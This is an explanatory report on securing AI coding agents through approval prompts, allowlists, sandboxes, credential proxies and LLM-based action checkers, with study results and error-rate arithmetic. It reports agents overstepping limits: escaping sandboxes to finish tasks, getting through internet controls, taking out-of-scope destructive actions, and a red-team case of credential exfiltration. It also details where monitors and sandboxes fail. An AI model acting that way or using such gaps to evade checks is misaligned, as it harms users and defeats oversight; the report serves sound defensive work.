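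Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect much from security training alone, though it does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

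Attention can also decline when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on public projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents may have improved during that time, but Yu considers habituation under a growing workload more likely.

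Some hands-off use comes from experience rather than fatigue. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they had stopped approving each step and instead stepped in when something went wrong. This can work well when the agent makes a bad edit, which the user can undo, but it is too late once the agent has deleted a database.

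Reports of damage include cases where users skipped approval and cases where they approved actions without enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have approved it. Some reports involved both.

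### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment measured attention more directly. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

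| Who refused the command | Number of cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the automated check | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check, a language model that reviews each action, caught 89%. Using both would have raised that only to 89.6%.

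Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session. If it did not, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through prompts faster. Even the 17% is low, so fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. Many testers may have been inattentive from the start or may not have understood the command.

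The testers also had little at stake. They were not working on their own code, they knew they were in a study, and a deleted file in a test environment would not have harmed them. A developer with access to her company's live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The comparison counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the result does not show how often the automated check interrupts harmless work.

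An analysis of real projects found a similar pattern among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and people may keep manual approval because their work is riskier.

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass. They made only 18 decisions, seven of them about out-of-bounds actions, and each prompt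 described the action in plain language. Developers face far more prompts, most of them harmless and many hard to read. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well people can review an agent's actions under better conditions.

The automated check became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. While it is on, Claude Code suspends allowlist rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the check. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches back to manual approval.

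### Central rules and expiry dates

An employer can control the allowlist centrally instead of leaving it to employees. With Anthropic's central settings, administrators can make Claude Code ignore the permission rules in users' and projects' files and can disable the mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its staff's use of Codex, with requirements that users cannot override. It also allows common harmless commands for everyone, so that developers do not each have to write the same rules.

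Central rules stop individual developers from widening the list, but developers then ask the administrator for wider access. If requests take a week, developers have a reason to press for one broad rule instead of five narrow ones, or to run another agent under a personal account. A central list therefore needs an administrator who can answer quickly and sees which refusals recur. Logs would help, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what agents did.

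Expiry dates would remove old permissions without anyone having to remember them. OpenAI's staff can approve an unfamiliar type of action once or for the current session only. An employer could also delete longer-lived rules that the agent had not used for a month, which would add no prompts until someone needed a deleted rule again. Expiry would help less with a Python rule that the agent uses every day, because the prompt would return and a tired developer would probably approve the same rule again.

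### Permissions for one task

A permission that covers only the current task does not accumulate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users control agents. Five of them predict permissions from context, such as the user's request, without asking the user to specify them. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely inspect or adjust.

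*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConLeash, a system that keeps permission prompts but changes the options they offer. If an agent looking for pricing data asks to search the sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder instead of allowing the search tool everywhere. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new one. On the researchers' own benchmark, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In a study with 16 people, participants chose these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" for a whole tool in the ordinary interface.

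ConLeash turns each choice into a reusable rule, so a careless choice still has lasting effects, though within a narrower scope. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

Asking people to write rules in advance did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment. One group of 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133. Perhaps setting rules made them less watchful, but the experiment was not designed to test why. Yan also recruited some of this group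 separately, after the initial random assignment.

### Plans instead of single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. These rates suggest that people read plans and use the chance to change them. A plan describes the work in terms of its purpose, and the user judges it once instead of judging every command. The two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance, however, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

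Developers also seem to want fewer, better-chosen interruptions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

However, approving a plan does not limit what the agent does afterwards. If the coding assistant proposes to install a missing package and rerun the tests, the developer can object to the package, but she can't see from the plan what the package's set-up code does. The agent may also depart from the plan when it meets an error. To make the approval binding, software would have to turn the plan into permits, as ToolFence does with a user's request.

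## What does a sandbox limit that an allowlist does not?

A sandbox limits what a program can affect while it runs, whichever command started it and whoever wrote it. A tool allowlist limits only which calls an agent can make, so someone has to foresee what each permitted call might do. A sandbox removes the need to do this for each command, but someone still has to list which files, network destinations and credentials the programs inside can use, and those lists have gaps too.

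### The coding assistant inside a sandbox

Suppose a test fails because a package is missing, and the coding assistant installs the package with the developer's approval. Neither the developer nor the assistant has read the package's set-up code. A well-configured sandbox limits that code in four ways.

1. Files: the installer can write to the project folder but nowhere else on the laptop. A strict sandbox also hides files outside the project, apart from those that programs need in order to run.
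2. Processes: the installer can start other programs, and those can start more. The operating system applies the same limits to all of them, so no new program gains access that the installer lacked.
3. Network: programs in the sandbox have no direct internet connection. They send each request to a proxy outside, which compares the destination with a list that includes the package registry.
4. Credentials: the developer's passwords stay outside the sandbox. If the assistant needs to upload code, a program outside checks the request and adds the password.

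If the set-up code tries to send the developer's passwords to a stranger's server, it finds no passwords and the connection fails. The same limits would apply to a script that the assistant wrote a second earlier. In general,

possible effects = what the program attempts ∩ what the sandbox permits.

An allowlist of commands tries to control what a program does, which is hard to predict for an interpreter such as Python. A sandbox limits what the program can access, whatever code it runs.

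A sandbox's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. The agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to distrust them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

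Real products are often less strict than the four limits above. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working folder and its subfolders, but they can read almost the whole computer. A user who wants to hide saved passwords has to block the folders that hold them, or block the entire home folder and then restore access to the project. By default, OpenAI's Codex also allows wide read access, limits writing to the project, and blocks internet access unless the user asks for it.

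### Why files and network need each other

Limits on files or on the network are much weaker alone than together, as the coding assistant's case shows.

| | Open network | Restricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Open files | A program can read a password and send it anywhere | A program can alter a file that software outside the sandbox later runs, with full network access |
| Restricted files | A program can send the project's source code anywhere | A program can affect only the project and the permitted destinations |

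Claude Code's defaults fall between the two rows because they restrict writing much more than reading. Under these defaults, the network limit is the main protection for saved passwords. One permitted destination that accepts uploads could expose files across the laptop, not just in the project.

### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the computer that runs them. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

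| Form | What separates the programs from the computer | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The computer's own kernel refuses access beyond set limits | Very little delay | Claude Code on a laptop |
| Container | The programs have their own file system but normally share the computer's kernel | The container has to start, and needs copies of files and tools | Code that Claude runs for users of its chat service |
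| Virtual machine | The programs have their own kernel, and a hypervisor keeps the machine separate | A whole operating system has to start | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work |

The separation generally gets stronger from top to bottom, but configuration matters as much as form. A virtual machine with the user's whole home folder attached exposes more files than operating-system restrictions that confine a program to one project. Anthropic's chat containers have an extra layer between the programs and the kernel, and they run on the company's servers, so they cannot reach the user's laptop. But their files disappear after each session, and the agent cannot work on a project in place.

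Anthropic chose its sandboxes partly based on who would use them. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can often judge whether a command deserves an exception. Cowork's users mostly can't, so Anthropic built it around a virtual machine, a boundary that does not rely on their approval. The virtual machine contains nothing from the computer except the folder that the user selects and the agent's own settings folder. Users or administrators can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

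The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, which caused practical problems. If the machine failed to start, the agent could not explain the error. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside it. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need other programs on the computer, such as databases. Those servers now run like any software the user installs, without the protection of the virtual machine. An employer therefore needs to ask what kind of sandbox an agent has and which parts of the agent run inside it.

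OpenAI had a different problem, because Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited a coding agent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why the company rejected the existing options. One was designed for applications whose access needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may need to use almost any program. Another was a disposable virtual machine, which would have separated Codex from the developer's actual project and tools and was not available on home editions of Windows.

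OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. To limit writing, it gives the sandbox an identity of its own, and Windows allows a change to a file only if

the user account may write there **and** the sandbox's identity may write there.

An account with broad access can then change files only in folders that the sandbox is also allowed to change. Limiting network access was harder. The first prototype used settings meant to keep programs from connecting, but even a program that wasn't malicious could ignore them. The final version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks one of these accounts from making any outside connection. Installing this version requires administrator rights, but the network limit no longer depends on each program following the settings.

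### Fewer prompts

Once the operating system enforces the limits, an agent can run many commands without asking for permission. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

The figure measures interruptions, not safety. The sandbox is designed to remove prompts for actions within its limits, and Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions it stopped. Having fewer prompts is still valuable if users give the remaining ones more attention. Those prompts should also matter more, since most of them presumably concern access beyond the sandbox.

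OpenAI said in May 2026 that its staff can run Codex in only two sandbox modes. One lets commands read files, and the other also lets them write to approved folders. A second AI agent approves Codex's low-risk requests to go beyond those limits, and high-risk ones if the user has clearly authorised them. The common commands that OpenAI allows for all its staff also run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

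OpenAI gives no figure for the reduction in prompts, and any figure would partly reflect the second agent and the permitted commands, not the sandbox alone. Sandboxes and approvals also serve different purposes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask.

### Permitted destinations are another allowlist

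A coding assistant with no network access cannot download a missing package, so most useful sandboxes permit connections to some destinations. Permitting a destination can allow much more than the employer intended, just as approving a tool can. For example, a developer might permit a code-hosting site so that the assistant can download libraries, but the assistant might also be able to publish files there.

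Anthropic learned from an outside report that its Cowork agent had sent a user's files to someone else's account through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work. The sandbox had correctly enforced its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now recommends treating each permitted destination as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available there.

To fix this, a proxy now checks the content of each request to the service and lets it through only if it carries the credential Anthropic issued for that session, so the agent can no longer use another person's account. This rule is more precise than a list of addresses, but whoever writes it has to know the service well.

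Claude Code's standard proxy checks the name of the requested site but does not examine the content of encrypted connections. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can therefore let data out, and that some programs may also be able to reach unlisted sites. An employer can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but has to set it up and maintain it.

### Changes to files the agent may edit

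The coding assistant needs to edit the project's files, and a sandbox cannot distinguish wanted edits from unwanted ones. The sandbox would let the assistant delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, or introduce a security flaw, because both change only files it is allowed to edit.

Version control, which records earlier versions of a project, makes many such changes reversible. Anthropic relies on this in Claude Code's automatic mode, where the agent can edit project files without a separate check because developers can review the changes later. But version control protects only what someone has recorded, so a spreadsheet of test results that nobody had added would be lost.

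An agent that can edit the whole project could also damage the history that the developer needs to undo the agent's work. OpenAI's first Windows design stopped sandboxed programs from writing to the folder that holds this history, and to two folders that belong to Codex and other agents.

A sandbox also has no effect on code that has left it. The sandbox may limit what a harmful function can do during testing, but if the developer accepts the function, it may later run on the company's servers with access to customer data. The employer still needs someone to review the code the assistant writes, or automated tests that the agent cannot change.

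### Exceptions and escapes

A sandbox protects only against programs that run inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the ordinary permission rules. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox. Some programs, such as the container software Docker, do not work in the sandbox, so developers may let them run outside it.

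If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Both defaults let the developer keep working, but they make the protection depend on the user noticing a warning or refusing a request. An employer can change both in the settings.

Agents may also find flaws in the sandbox itself. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents got through controls meant to keep them off the internet. Anthropic found that widely used components, such as hypervisors, had held up, while the parts it built itself had failed. This is a reason to use established software for the outer boundary, though the package service in OpenAI's incident was a third-party product with previously unknown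 flaws.

### Reducing what remains within reach

If a sandbox can fail, it matters how much access an agent gains when it does. Employers can reduce this in several ways.

The simplest limit is to remove network access when the task does not need it. The coding assistant could first install its packages in an environment that contains no private code. The employer could then disconnect that environment, add the project and let the assistant run the tests. The assistant would have to stop if another package was missing, so this works best for projects whose dependencies are known in advance. For tasks that require some web research, OpenAI configures Codex to use stored copies of web pages instead of live ones.

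If a sandbox has to connect to a service, the employer also has to limit what that service can contact. A package service that can reach the whole internet undermines a sandbox that permits only that service. After the July incident, OpenAI said it had built network controls so that compromising one program or supporting service would not be enough to give access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also testing those controls continuously with simulated attacks.

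Credentials need similar limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code uploads code to GitHub without giving the agent the user's password or access token.

1. The program in the sandbox sends its request to a proxy outside, with a credential that works only with that proxy.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the agent is uploading to the branch (the separate line of changes) that it was assigned.
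3. If both are acceptable, the proxy adds the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Someone who stole the sandbox's credential could not use it to log in to GitHub directly. They could still use it to make harmful changes to the assigned branch, so the limits on the proxy matter as much as the secrecy of the token.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. A credential stolen from a one-hour task would be useless the next day, although an attacker could still use it during that hour. Cowork gives each session a limited credential that can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

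The agencies also warn about services that attackers can use to reach other services. In their hypothetical example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by a customer-support agent, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate networks and credentials would confine the attacker to customer support, unless another barrier also failed.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting through both is

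0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If one flaw or one stolen password opens both barriers, the chance is still 5%, so the second barrier should use different credentials and, where practical, different software.

### Official guidance in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). It recommends isolation alongside a list of approved tools and versions. It also recommends keeping high-risk agents separate and running agents where they cannot write to logs. That last measure would have stopped the agencies' hypothetical patching agent from deleting firewall logs at an insider's request.

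The UK's NCSC published more specific advice on 20 August, after several incidents with AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends blocking network connections by default where possible, and using allowlists or proxies for the connections an agent needs. It also recommends separating the environment where an agent runs code from its supporting services and from the model. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

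News reports differ on when the NCSC recommends sandboxes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, while DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that agents should always run in a sandbox. Both reports may be correct if every agent needs some sandbox and riskier ones need a stronger one. DIGIT also reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach for particularly risky work.

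NIST was at an earlier stage and in January asked the public for information on securing AI agents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it observed that some organisations already applied least privilege. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists least privilege combined with isolation and sandboxing among the themes of the replies. Respondents' support does not show that a particular sandbox works, and many respondents were technology companies.

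The May guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some companies already go further. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

### Upkeep and lost functionality

A sandbox needs fewer entries than a command list when an agent runs many different commands in one place. The developer whose assistant ran 60 different Python commands in a day could let them all run in a sandbox without a prompt, as long as the commands used only the project folder and permitted destinations. A broad rule allowing Python would also be much less dangerous in a sandbox.

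A sandbox's advantage over an allowlist shrinks when the work often requires new connections. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability must be configured, and anything that requires the network or the user's computer weakens the isolation. A tool list is easier to maintain for an agent with five narrow functions, such as checking an order or booking a delivery. Such an agent may never run its own code, so a code sandbox would add little to an enforced tool list with rules on arguments.

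Sandbox lists can widen, as tool lists can. When a developer permits a new site in Claude Code, the permission can last into later sessions. Claude Code also combines the folders that an administrator opens for writing with any that the user adds, so users can extend their employer's list. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse unlisted sites without asking the user, but they then have to handle requests for legitimate ones.

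Restricting an agent unavoidably removes some functionality. When Davidovich and colleagues restricted coding agents, the agents completed somewhat fewer tasks, even among those that were still possible, and spent extra effort on workarounds. Telling an agent about its limits at the start might save some of that effort, but it would not provide a missing connection that the task needs.

Isolation can also hide an agent's work from the employer. Security software on a laptop normally records which programs run and which files they open, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export the agent's event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but doesn't show them what the agent is doing as it happens. A company that relies on its laptop software to detect attacks would need another source of records before using such a sandbox widely.

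## What can monitoring catch, and how often does it err?

A sandbox permits every action within its limits, including unwanted ones. Monitoring examines the actions themselves, and checking each action before it runs can stop many dangerous ones. How many the check misses depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated what the agent may do. In Anthropic's own tests, the automated check in Claude Code missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions, but independent tests with deliberately vague requests found much higher miss rates.

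### Before, during or after the action

Suppose the coding assistant is about to upload a customer file to a public website. A check before the action can stop the upload. An alert during the run arrives after the file has left, but someone can still stop the assistant before it uploads another. Someone who reads the log the next day can't stop anything, but the company learns which customers to warn.

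| Form of monitoring | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Check before an action | The action itself, even one that nobody could undo | Harm from actions that skip the check or that it wrongly allows |
| Alert during a run | Later steps of the same task | Whatever the agent did before someone responded |
| Log reviewed afterwards | Repeats, and further damage from a leaked password | Everything in the run, unless a backup can reverse it |

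An alert prevents a particular harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm occurs.

An agent can delete a database in seconds, so only a check beforehand can stop it. In one case inside Anthropic, such a check stopped Claude from ending processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Anthropic reports that ending them would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An alert might have come too late to save those jobs. But a check happens before anyone knows what the action will do, while a later review can use the whole run, including the results.

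### How Claude Code checks an action

Claude Code's automatic mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second language model. Anthropic's documentation and its March 2026 account of the design describe the steps an action goes through.

1. The software applies any rules that the user or employer has set. A matching rule usually settles the matter, apart from the very broad ones that this mode suspends.
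2. Safe tools pass without a check. These include tools that only read or search files. Edits to files in the project also pass, apart from certain protected files.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, without reasoning first, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model receives the same information again and reasons before it decides. This slower review can overrule the filter.
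5. If the review also blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach.

The model works from a list of things to block, such as leaking data, weakening security settings and changing shared systems without permission. Employers can add their own rules and name the services they trust. One of the list's exceptions covers packages that the project already declares as dependencies, so the coding assistant could install a missing declared package, and the check might not examine its set-up code.

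If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Repeated refusals originally ended a session if no user was present, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now skips only the refused actions and keeps working.

The check also covers any agents that the first agent creates. It reviews each task before the first agent hands it over, because the second agent receives the instructions as though they came from the user, and a dangerous task could look authorised.

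By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent in Codex that reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. This requires fewer reviews, but the reviewer does not look for harmful edits to files the sandbox already lets Codex change.

### What the checker receives

In the March design, the checker received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic withholds the explanations because they could lead the checker to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It withholds tool output because prompt injections usually arrive there. A separate filter scans the output and warns the agent about suspicious text.

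Anthropic also tested the alternatives. The checker did worse on overeager actions when it received the explanations and tool output. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

However, withholding tool output can deprive the checker of evidence it needs. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Anthropic has since given the checker some facts that the software collects itself, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The checker now also receives the project's file of standing instructions for the agent.

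The checker treats a limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block an action. But it rereads the conversation for these limits at each check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### The March 2026 results

The false-positive rate of such a check is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured both rates on three sets of actions.

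| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review removed about 95% of the false positives, but it also missed more of the dangerous actions. Misses on the overeager actions more than doubled. An employer that cared only about safety might prefer the fast filter alone, but that filter would block one harmless call in 12.

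The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday work and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Since 6.6% of 52 actions is not a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out those that nobody noticed. A checker might also find those harder to recognise. The synthetic leaks avoid the sample-size problem, but they are artificial and cover only one kind of harm.

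In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

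Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Testers in Anthropic's later study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so few people may be that careful. The original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended isolated environments, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

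### How many blocks are right?

A low false-positive rate does not mean that most blocks are correct. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are dangerous. The 20 is an assumption, because Anthropic does not report how common dangerous calls are. At the March error rates, the check would

- stop 0.83 × 20 ≈ 17 dangerous calls
- miss about 3
- block 0.004 × 9,980 ≈ 40 harmless calls.

The share of blocks that are right is then

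16.6 / (16.6 + 39.9) ≈ 0.29, or about 29%.

About seven in ten blocks would be mistakes, even though the check allows 99.6% of harmless calls. Harmless calls are so common that the 0.4% blocked by mistake outnumber the dangerous calls. If 2 in 10,000 calls were dangerous, about 4% of blocks would be correct, compared with about 81% if 200 were.

This makes the number of blocks a poor measure of a check's value. The payroll company Gusto had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is "doing real work". But if a session contains 26 harmless calls, the chance of at least one false positive is

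1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

If the errors are independent, Gusto's figure could arise even if none of the calls were dangerous. To find out how useful the blocks are, someone would have to examine a sample and decide which were right.

### Tests against attackers

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the check. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

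Anthropic had never received some of those attacks, so the improvement was not limited to examples it had studied. On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. It does not report how the change affected false positives. The 7% also can't replace the 17%, which was measured on different actions.

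In August, Anthropic published a test of prompt injection that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The benefit of a check is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, although OpenAI has since released a newer version.

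### When nobody has stated the limits

Anthropic's 17% came from its own employees' sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same check on 128 deliberately vague requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague.

Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, partly because edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something, skip the check. Among the 160 actions the checker did review, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not see the two results as contradictory.

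A later study explains much of the difference. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests through Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and their checkers approved between 54% and 93% of them. For 132 of the 143, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so the checkers would have had to guess it.

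The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as that the agent may delete only the user's own files in a certain project. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, before and after | Harmless actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

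Adding one sentence that stated the limits reduced both kinds of error, which making a checker stricter or more lenient cannot normally do. It also kept the agents within scope. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. An employer may therefore gain more from clear requests and standing rules than from a better checker.

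The size of the gain is less certain. Claude Code's result is based on 24 out-of-scope actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions, so its verdict on the same action can change. Yang and colleagues also took the added sentences from the benchmark's own answers, which meant the sentences were always correct and complete. Employees would have to write their own without those answers.

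Stronger models did not solve the problem. When the researchers gave Codex's original requests to a more capable OpenAI model, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. With a stronger Claude model, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the model had refused to answer all 197 requests for the slower review, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. As a result, false positives on another set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

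A checker can miss violations of even clear limits if it cannot tell what an action affects. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in earlier tool output. In a common test procedure with nine models, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when the limits were clear but the tool output was hidden, and 4% when they could see the output. This is evidence against withholding tool output, but the material the checkers read contained no prompt injections, so the study did not measure how well withholding protects against them. A reasonable compromise would be for trusted software to look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the checker.

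Codex had a different fault. It rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with clear limits, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. Its written reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A user may have no right to request even a small action, such as deleting a colleague's file.

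### Records of who did what for whom

After an incident, the employer needs to know what happened and who asked for it. Ordinary logs often can't show this if the agent used an employee's account. Giving agents their own accounts helps, but the record also has to name the person the agent was working for.

For the coding assistant, a useful record might look like this.

| Entry | Who acted | For whom | What happened | Followed from |
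|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Herself | Asked why a test fails | – |
| 2 | Coding assistant | Developer | Ran the test, under a saved rule | 1 |
| 3 | Test program | Coding assistant | Reported a missing package | 2 |
| 4 | Coding assistant | Developer | Installed the package, after the automated check allowed it | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Package set-up code | Coding assistant | Contacted an unknown server | 4 |

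The last column lets an investigator trace the unknown server back to the developer's question. Without that column, entry 5 would show only that a laptop connected to an unknown server. The record should also state whether a person, a saved rule or the checker allowed each call, since "approved" alone could mean any of them. Entry 5 has to come from the operating system or the network, because the assistant's log includes the install command but may not include everything the set-up code did.

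*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, calls such links execution provenance and distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. In the example, the error message in entry 3 influenced the decision to install a package but did not justify it, because the developer had only asked why the test failed. If several agents share the work, each agent's entries also need to refer to the request it received from the others.

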